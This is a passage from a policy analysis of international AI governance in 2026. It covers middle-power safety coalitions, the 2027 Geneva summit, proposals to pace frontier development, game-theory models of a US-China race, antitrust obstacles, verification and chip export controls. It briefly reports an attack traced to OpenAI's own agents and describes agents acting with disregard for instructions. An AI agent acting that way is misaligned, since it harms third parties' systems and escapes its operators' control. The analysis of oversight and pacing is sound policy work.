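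Because allies also depend on American models, they are reluctant to quarrel with the United States and, since June, to rely on its leadership. According to a Euronews report cited by PYMNTS, the ban on Anthropic's models heightened fears of a US "kill switch" over other countries' AI. Li (2026) observed in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that the executives at Evian were asking for global rules while US strategic interests increasingly shaped those rules. Canada is trying to keep its options open. Carney accepted American leadership at Evian, signed the Norwegian and Finnish appeal in September, and has announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, a Canadian developer.

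Few governments can judge a frontier model for themselves. Britain has an institute that can, while Kenya and Moldova would have to rely on somebody else's tests. A common standard could worsen this inequality if it let the countries with laboratories decide which models were safe for everyone. Sharing test facilities and sending examiners from smaller countries to work in London or Singapore would help.

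Secrecy makes it harder for one country to accept another's tests. Fortune (2026) wrote in July that the Trump administration had been restricting and selectively releasing frontier models "with few rules or transparency". Because the NSA's benchmark was classified and CAISI's evaluations were unpublished, a country like Norway could not check which dangers the American examiners had looked for.

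#### A US-led body or a UN one

The proposals also differ on who should belong. A coalition led by the United States would be small enough to act quickly, and its members could share classified results. It would also include the government with the most power over the leading developers. But it would leave out China, whose models can endanger members' hospitals and power grids too, and its members would depend on a White House that has changed its AI policy several times in a year.

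A UN institution would be open to China, which signed the declarations at Bletchley Park and the 2025 Paris summit, and to countries that use models without building any. Before the September launch, Carney moved in this direction by saying that the United States, China, France and Canada had to join forces on regulation (Yeni Şafak's *Carney urges major AI powers to ensure 'safe, effective' tech*). He has also spoken to other leaders about a "technology stability" board. The UN route would be slow because the body has nearly 200 members, and Trump has already rejected it.

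Governments could use both a small group and a broad one, as they have long done in nuclear policy. The IAEA is open to almost every country, while the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a much smaller group of exporting countries, agrees on what its members will sell and to whom. For AI, a small group could write the tests and exchange secret results, and a UN body could collect incident reports and call meetings. The group at Evian and the group in New York asked for different things. The Paris call, which builds on the institutes' network and remains open to any country, could be a starting point for either.

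### Could middle powers make safety tests a condition of sale?

In a commentary summarised in PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026), Gordon LaForge and Robert C. Orr argue that middle powers, meaning influential countries that are not superpowers, should set common safety requirements without waiting for the United States or China. Only companies that meet the requirements could sell in their markets. The requirements would include mandatory testing before deployment and independent audits. LaForge and Orr name India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the EU's members as possible participants, and want these governments to share test facilities and monitor incidents together.

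These countries have more than two billion people and a combined economy larger than that of the United States, so developers have more reason to meet a shared standard than one set by a single member. Suppose that Corvane, the invented developer with about $1 billion in annual revenue, earns 30% of it in the coalition's markets and 1% in South Africa, and that tests and audits cost it $30 million a year. If South Africa alone required them, Corvane would leave rather than spend $30 million to protect $10 million of sales, but it would pay for them if the whole coalition did, because $300 million of sales would be at stake.

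Europe has already shown that developers will accept modest safety demands in exchange for market access. The AI Act makes safety duties a condition of selling to about 450 million people, and nearly every large American developer signed the Code of Practice. Meta refused to sign but stayed in the market. The coalition's requirements would be somewhat harder to accept, because a developer could not sell until it had passed.

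The calculation changes if the US government intervenes. Corvane might be willing to spend $30 million on tests, but Trump could respond with tariffs on Japanese cars or forbid Corvane to show its model to foreign examiners. Each member of the coalition would then have a reason to make a separate deal with Washington, and the members are already not especially united. Of the countries LaForge and Orr name, South Africa and eight EU members signed the September call at its launch, while India, Japan, South Korea and Brazil did not.

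The members would also suffer if developers refused. An office that lost its best drafting tool could manage with an older or cheaper one, but a hospital's security team might have no good substitute for a model that finds flaws in the hospital's software. Keeping such a model out of Brazil would not stop criminals elsewhere from using it against Brazilian hospitals. If only American developers withdrew, customers might switch to Chinese models, so the coalition would have to apply the same tests to those.

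Middle powers could make their threat less harmful to carry out by leaving existing models on sale and applying the condition only to new ones, with an exception for cyber defenders. If a developer refused, its customers would keep using its older models for a while. Developers would be more likely to believe this limited threat because it would be easier to carry out.

The coalition would strengthen its position further by building its own models, though this would take years and a great deal of money. A note by Yoshua Bengio and other researchers argues that mid-sized economies should develop advanced AI together. It warns that countries without frontier models or the hardware to train them "will have to choose between dependence and weakness" (Paris Peace Forum, *A multinational effort needed to preserve technological sovereignty on advanced AI*, 2025). Canada and Norway have started more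 modestly, with a statement on cooperation in sovereign technology and AI (Government of Canada, *Canada-Norway Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation*, 2026).

Some middle powers already have another kind of leverage. Nearly all advanced AI chips depend on Dutch lithography machines and Japanese materials, and most of their memory comes from South Korean factories. Withholding these supplies would hurt American developers far more than losing customers in Brazil would. But it would also invite severe retaliation and damage the supplying countries' own companies, so it is hard to imagine a government doing it over a safety audit.

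On balance, the coalition has enough leverage to demand tests and audits that cost a developer a few percent of its revenue, but it probably could not make an American company abandon a model that the White House wanted on the market. The proposal would depend heavily on the EU, which has the largest rich market in the group and the only law with serious fines. The other members could begin by requiring the same safety reports and outside evaluations that developers already prepare for the EU. This would cost the companies little, and Washington would find it harder to portray as a new trade barrier.

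### What Geneva is expected to decide

LaForge and Orr want middle powers to bring a joint safety agenda, with clear red lines for frontier development, to the next global summit, in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. That would revive the task governments took on in Seoul and dropped in Paris.

The Swiss hosts have planned a broader agenda for the 2027 summit in Geneva. Its two priorities are AI as a driver of prosperity and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda* (2026). Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* gives the motto as "Bridging Innovation and Trust". Fabiola Gianotti, the Swiss delegate in charge, ran CERN, the European physics laboratory, for a decade and so has experience getting many governments to fund one scientific institution.

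Switzerland aims to establish "stable and effective processes" for global discussions on AI governance (Rediff's *Switzerland To Lead Global AI Governance Discussions In 2027* (2026)). Until now each summit host has largely chosen its own subject, so the thresholds promised in Seoul could disappear in Paris. A permanent secretariat that carried unfinished business from one summit to the next would make it harder to drop such commitments. Geneva also hosted the first UN Global Dialogue on AI governance in July 2026, where a Swiss minister asked for a "genuinely multi-stakeholder" process, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026).

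Switzerland announced these plans before the Hugging Face attack became public, and it has time to change them. By the time of the summit, the November signatories will have had seven months to publish their first test results, which would give delegates something concrete to examine. If the Geneva summit also ends without thresholds, the next summit at which they could be agreed is in the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

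## Competition with China and proposals to slow development together

On 28 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents, employees of frontier AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to the programmer Simon Willison, the letter had 1,324 signatories, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

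According to Fortune, the letter says that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools" to slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asks Washington to help build them. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* points out that the letter does not call for a stop or a pause. The blogger thezvi endorsed the request in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* and took it as proof that many employees expect AI research to speed up soon and are frightened of the result.

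### Amodei's three steps

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that developers should slow down now. His first reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do with the same disregard for instructions.

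He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about deception or loss of control. Today's models can, and he believes that an extra year or two of such research could greatly reduce the danger. Companies would keep training models under his plan, but would take longer to make each one safe. The plan has three steps:

- each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
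- developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported the proposal, and Altman promised that OpenAI would admit evaluators too. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins". Alberto also quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which described the plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and shut the country out of global governance.

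The table compares the steps with what had happened by early December.

| Step | Progress |
|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic has begun working with them; the White House accord asks its signatories for an outside auditor, with no promise of daily access |
| Coordination among democracies | The accord's signatories promised to meet on safety standards; the accord sets no limit on speed |
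| Coordination with China | Washington and Beijing announced a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents; neither announcement mentions slowing down |

In November 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress write the idea into law. His outline includes risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators, and "speed limits" to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still considers a complete halt infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

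Critics doubt that Amodei is the right person to set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company gains if everyone slows down and the ranking stays the same. That interest is little evidence about whether the danger is real, but it is a good reason for a government to set the limits, and Amodei has asked for legislation.

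*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by thezvi, disagrees with Amodei about the danger itself. Amodei assumes that careful companies can make the risk very small, and that a careful leader raises the others to its standard. Someone who considers even Anthropic's standard far too low sees Anthropic mainly as a company that speeds up the whole field.

### Why both sides race when both would rather slow down

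Any laboratory that slowed down alone would put itself at too great a disadvantage, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Countries face the same problem, which a small game with invented numbers illustrates.

The United States and China each choose to restrain or to race. If both restrain, each gets a result worth 60. If only one races, it gets a lead worth 100 and the other gets 20. If both race, each gets 50, since neither gains a lasting lead and both spend heavily. An AI disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Both governments believe that the chance of disaster is 10% if one country races, 20% if both do, and zero if neither does. Racing alone is therefore worth 90% of 100, or 90, and the other results are adjusted for risk in the same way. In each cell, the American result comes first.

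| Low danger | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | 18, 90 |
| **US races** | 90, 18 | 40, 40 |

The United States does better by racing whether China shows restraint (90 rather than 60) or races too (40 rather than 18). China faces the same choice, so both race and get 40, although both would prefer the 60 they would get if both showed restraint. Promising restraint doesn't change the outcome, because either country would gain 30 by breaking the promise while the other kept it.

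Now suppose both governments believe that the chance of disaster is 50% if one country races and 60% if both do.

| High danger | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 60, 60 | 10, 50 |
| **US races** | 50, 10 | 20, 20 |

Mutual restraint is now stable, because if China restrains, the United States does 10 worse by racing than by restraining too. With these values, racing alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of disaster passes 40%. But a race is also stable, because a country that expects its rival to race gets 20 by racing and 10 by restraining. Each government should restrain only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same.

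Inspection can make restraint stable even when both sides think the danger is low. Suppose a country that cheats undetected gets 90, but one that is caught gains no lead, because its rival starts racing at once and both end up with 40. If inspectors catch 70% of cheats, cheating is worth 55 on average (0.7 × 40 + 0.3 × 90), which is less than the 60 from keeping the agreement. If they catch only half, cheating is worth 65 and the agreement fails. Inspectors must catch more than 60% of cheats to make cheating worth less than keeping the agreement.

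Two governments with the same values can therefore disagree about a slowdown because one thinks the danger is small or that it could not detect cheating in time. The low-danger table fits Trump's remark that whoever wins AI wins, and the high-danger table fits Amodei's essay.

Researchers have found similar patterns in more careful models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a game with invented rewards, in which players commit to safe or unsafe development throughout. In this game, unsafe development is the only stable outcome if the maximum risk is below about 52%, and safe development is the only one if it is above about 92%. Between those figures, either can be stable.

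*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two companies that can adjust their speed to any level from a pause to a full race. It finds that at moderate levels of danger, they might either race or pace themselves. Faster progress in safety research and more patience both favour pacing, but even very fast safety progress does not rule out a race.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) makes a more pessimistic argument. It argues that fear of disaster is no reason for a country to wait if a rival is going to race anyway, because a disaster caused by the rival would hit the country whether it waited or raced. The paper assumes that the winner takes everything and the loser gives up its sovereignty.

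That assumption matters a great deal. If second place in the high-danger table were worth 60 before allowing for disaster, instead of 20, a country that held back while its rival raced would get 30. Joining the race would get it only 20, so restraint would be the better choice whatever the rival did. A government that could credibly promise not to use a lead in AI to dominate others would give them less reason to race, but it is hard to see how Washington or Beijing could make that promise believable.

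### What makes a race more dangerous

The standard model of such a race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* finishes first. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

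A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows its own capability or anyone else's. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε improves its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* × *e*. The cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/*n*. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

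*s* × *e* / μ = 1/*n*, so *s* = μ / (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1.

The chance of disaster is 1 − *s*. The next table uses the model's formulas with μ = 1, which makes skill and risk-taking about equally important.

| Chance of disaster | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows any capability | 50% | 0% | 80% |
| Each team knows only its own | 67% | 56% | 83% |
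| Everyone knows everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% |

These results come from a simple model with one race and one prize, so they cannot be used to estimate the real chance of disaster. They are more useful for showing what raises or lowers the risk. In the model, the race is safer when the teams are less hostile to each other and when skill matters more than cutting corners. Having fewer teams usually makes it safer too, although extra teams can reduce the risk if each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal.

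In the model, the risk rises when teams know each other's capabilities. A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners on safety. Without that knowledge, it has to allow for the chance that it is already far ahead, which weakens that reason. When all capabilities are known, the leader's safety equals its lead over the second team divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

The information in the model is about capability, so this result need not count against inspections. An inspector could confirm that a company had run its safety tests without telling rivals how close the company was to a new AI model. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder to build trust, and that teams that coordinate might agree to take fewer risks than they would alone.

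A newer paper, *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), separates three reasons to race: impatience, indifference to harm to others, and the contest for the prize. An agreement between two rivals mainly addresses the contest. It leaves both free to impose risks on the rest of the world, so outsiders also have reason to want a say in the pace of development.

### Would a review give away the American lead?

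In May, Trump cited the threat from China to explain why he withdrew the first draft of his executive order. The strength of that argument depends on how large the American lead is and on what a given rule would delay.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That estimate predates Mythos and later models. Alberto wrote in September that China was too far behind to threaten the Western lead. But Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that China remained close enough to believe it could catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

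The table shows how much of each lead a delay would use up if China kept developing AI and the United States made no progress during the delay.

| Delay | 4-month lead | 7-month lead | 14-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 days (the GPT-5.6 preview) | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| 30 days | 25% | 14% | 7% |
| 60 days | 49% | 28% | 14% |

Even on these pessimistic assumptions, a 60-day review would use up just under half of the shortest lead. The actual loss would be smaller, because a review before release delays customers' access while engineers keep working.

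Suppose Corvane, the invented developer, finishes a model every three months. It completes one on 1 March, hands it to the NSA for 60 days and immediately starts on the next one. Customers get the first model on 30 April. The second is ready on 1 June and reaches them on 31 July. Each model arrives 60 days late, but the delays do not accumulate, and Corvane's own research is not delayed.

If a rule instead stopped development for 60 days after each model, four models would take 20 months rather than 12. Corvane would then be eight months behind its old schedule, which is more than the average lead. The claim that regulation forfeits the lead is therefore a serious objection to a pause on development, such as the one in the Sanders bill, but a weak one to the American AI Security Act or the FRONTIER Act.

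When a release is delayed, the developer still loses revenue that would have paid for research, and some foreign customers may choose a Chinese model in the meantime. But the delay also slows Chinese developers to some extent, because they cannot copy a model through distillation until they can send it questions.

A review before release would also hardly affect the pace of development if developers mainly use their best models internally to build better ones. Amodei wants a year or two of extra time, which is longer than the average American lead of seven months. The United States could get that much time only if China also slowed down or fell further behind.

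### Why the companies cannot simply agree

Suppose Anthropic, OpenAI and Google agreed that none of them would train a model above a certain size before 2028. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, including those that limit output, as illegal without weighing their benefits. A promise to hold back a better product looks a lot like one of these. The companies would risk prosecution, and customers could sue for three times their losses. Plaintiffs have already sued over alleged coordination of this kind.

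Safety is a poor defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an association of engineers had banned competitive bidding because it feared that low bids would produce unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court refused to weigh that argument because Congress had chosen competition, and an industry that considers competition dangerous has to ask Congress for an exception.

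Article 101 of the EU treaty is even more relevant because it prohibits agreements that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment". In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond the legal minimum. The Commission treated this agreement as a limit on technical development.

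The treaty allows an agreement that improves products or technology, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary and leaves some competition in place. In 1999 the Commission let washing-machine makers agree to stop selling their least efficient models, because buyers would save electricity and power stations would pollute less. AI developers could argue that avoiding a catastrophe benefits consumers more than a smaller electricity bill does, but they would find that benefit much harder to measure.

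Companies can still do a good deal alone. Anthropic decided on its own to admit embedded evaluators, and that decision doesn't restrain any other company. Agreeing on test methods is also legally safer than agreeing on a release date. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei wants companies to start on voluntary standards while Congress works on a law, but he accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support.

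The government could provide that support in at least three ways:

- Congress could exempt agreements on AI safety from antitrust law and appoint a supervisor to monitor the companies' talks.
- Officials could sponsor a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust suits for what they do under it. The Federal Emergency Management Agency did this in 2020 so that competitors could coordinate supplies of masks and other protective equipment.
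- Congress could set the limit itself. A company that obeys a speed limit has not conspired with anyone.

The last option is the best way to limit the speed of development. It binds companies that would refuse to sign, such as Meta, and avoids the industry self-regulation that Karpf objects to. An exemption or a sponsored agreement would be quicker, but neither would protect the companies from the European Commission.

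### What verification would have to detect

Under the low-danger table, an agreement with China holds only if each side expects to catch most cheating in time. A large training run is the easiest thing to look for. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, performs roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second in training, so a run of 10^26 operations would take about 32,000 of them three months. A cluster of that size needs tens of megawatts of power and a large cooling system, both of which are hard to hide from satellites and spies.

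Inspectors could know that a data centre exists without knowing whether it is being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To find out, they would need records from the chips, or access to the staff and logs. They would also have to look for a training run that a country had split among several ordinary data centres.

The letter's signatories want to pace automated research, which is even harder to detect. A company that used 10,000 copies of a model to develop its successor would be using its chips much as it does when it serves customers. It might find a better training method without ever starting a training run large enough to attract attention. Embedded evaluators could notice, because they would see how the company divided its computing power among projects, but neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other's evaluators into its best laboratory.

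*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that a race takes time and money from safety research, makes the parties more secretive and makes cooperation on safety much harder. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain. Governments therefore have reason to develop inspection tools before they need them.

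A report by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare verification measures and draw up joint guidelines for rapid gains in AI capability. Countries with national AI institutes would work on the technology together.

The institute's experts would slow only the riskiest research. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues suggest that governments define thresholds at which automated research becomes dangerous. A company that passed one would have incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to spreading the benefits of existing models. The experts are not certain that pacing would do more good than harm. Their version would probably sacrifice less than a general slowdown, but inspectors would have to judge the purpose of each research project, which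 is much harder than counting chips.

### Chip controls and the lead they protect

The United States could also gain time by slowing China's AI development. Fist and colleagues want to extend the American lead to give developers more time to manage risks and diplomats more bargaining power. Amodei combines pacing with restrictions on the chips and chipmaking equipment China can buy.

Recent American policy toward China has been inconsistent. In December 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Lau and colleagues report that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling the H200 in China.

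In November the department moved in the other direction with a new rule. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The rule also formally rescinded Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on exports of model weights. Dropping that control was odd, because five months earlier the department had used its powers against people who never received any weights.

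Congress is close to going further, with chip restrictions proposed for the annual defence bill. The restrictions come from three bills that gained momentum from scrutiny of Nvidia's dealings with Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| AI Overwatch Act | Block sales of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell to China for at least 18 months, and limit Chinese companies' remote use of advanced chips abroad |
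| Chip Security Act | Require a way to track the location or inventory of advanced chips sent abroad |
| Match Act | Press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment for China, then apply American controls to their companies if talks fail |

Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reported that Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed on 3 December to include the chip export bills in the annual defence bill. He was the last lawmaker whose approval was needed. By 4 December the final text had not appeared and neither chamber had voted on it, but Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. The administration had commented on the export bills without endorsing them, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Darrell West of the Brookings Institution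 expects Trump to sign almost anything in the package because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

The main objection to export controls is that they push China to do without American chips. A former congressman makes this argument in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), a partisan Townhall article with a good example. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles, and foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites with no American parts and advertising the fact. He says Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in China in the first half of 2026, up from just over 300,000 a year earlier.

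Those figures also matter for verification. If a Huawei chip did a third as much work as an H100, China could complete a run of 10^26 operations in three months with about a sixth of that half-year's shipments, and none of those chips would carry an American tracker. But the figures do not show that controls have failed, because Huawei would have tried to replace Nvidia anyway, and the Match Act targets the equipment that Chinese factories need to make such chips.

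The other objection is that controls make the rivalry more hostile. In the race model, the leader's safety depends on its lead divided by enmity. If the lead is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, safety is 0.4. Controls that double the lead raise safety to 0.8 if enmity stays the same, but if they also double enmity, safety stays at 0.4.

A longer lead over China helps only if developers use the extra time to improve safety. None of the three bills would require that, and an American company 12 months ahead of China may still have a rival in San Francisco two weeks behind it. Chip controls therefore make much more sense alongside a domestic rule on frontier developers than as a substitute for one, but Congress is about to pass the controls without such a rule.

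### The dialogue with China

Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start official talks on AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. Earlier cooperation was little more than a 2024 understanding between Xi and Biden that humans must control decisions to fire nuclear weapons.

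In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China on risks and benefits, which would meet again by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the Chinese one calls the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

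The announcement set no starting date for the incident channel. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted that the announcement also left open which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other.

Three experts offered suggestions to VOA. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought an AI agent breaking into computers in either country would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shut down a hospital. His colleague Melanie Sisson said both leaders should hear quickly of any incident affecting nuclear command systems.

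Triolo also pointed out that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents. No federal law in the United States requires this. If an American company's AI agent hacked a Chinese hospital, American officials might learn of it from the Chinese government. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline would give American officials incident reports to send through the channel, a practical argument its sponsors could make to members of Congress who care mainly about China.

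McGuire thinks that September's modest results may be close to the most the two countries can achieve together, though he expects talks to help each side understand the risks. An incident channel is a sensible first step because neither country has to slow down or reveal its best model to use it. If it works, each side will also learn how honestly the other reports its accidents, which both would need to know before agreeing to anything harder to check.

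Public reporting does not make clear whether the November exchange took place. The two governments have extended their trade truce by two months, to about 10 January 2027, and the defence bill with its chip controls could become law before then. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, suggested in May that keeping chips out of the AI talks might improve the atmosphere. That will be difficult if the talks resume just after the chip controls become law.
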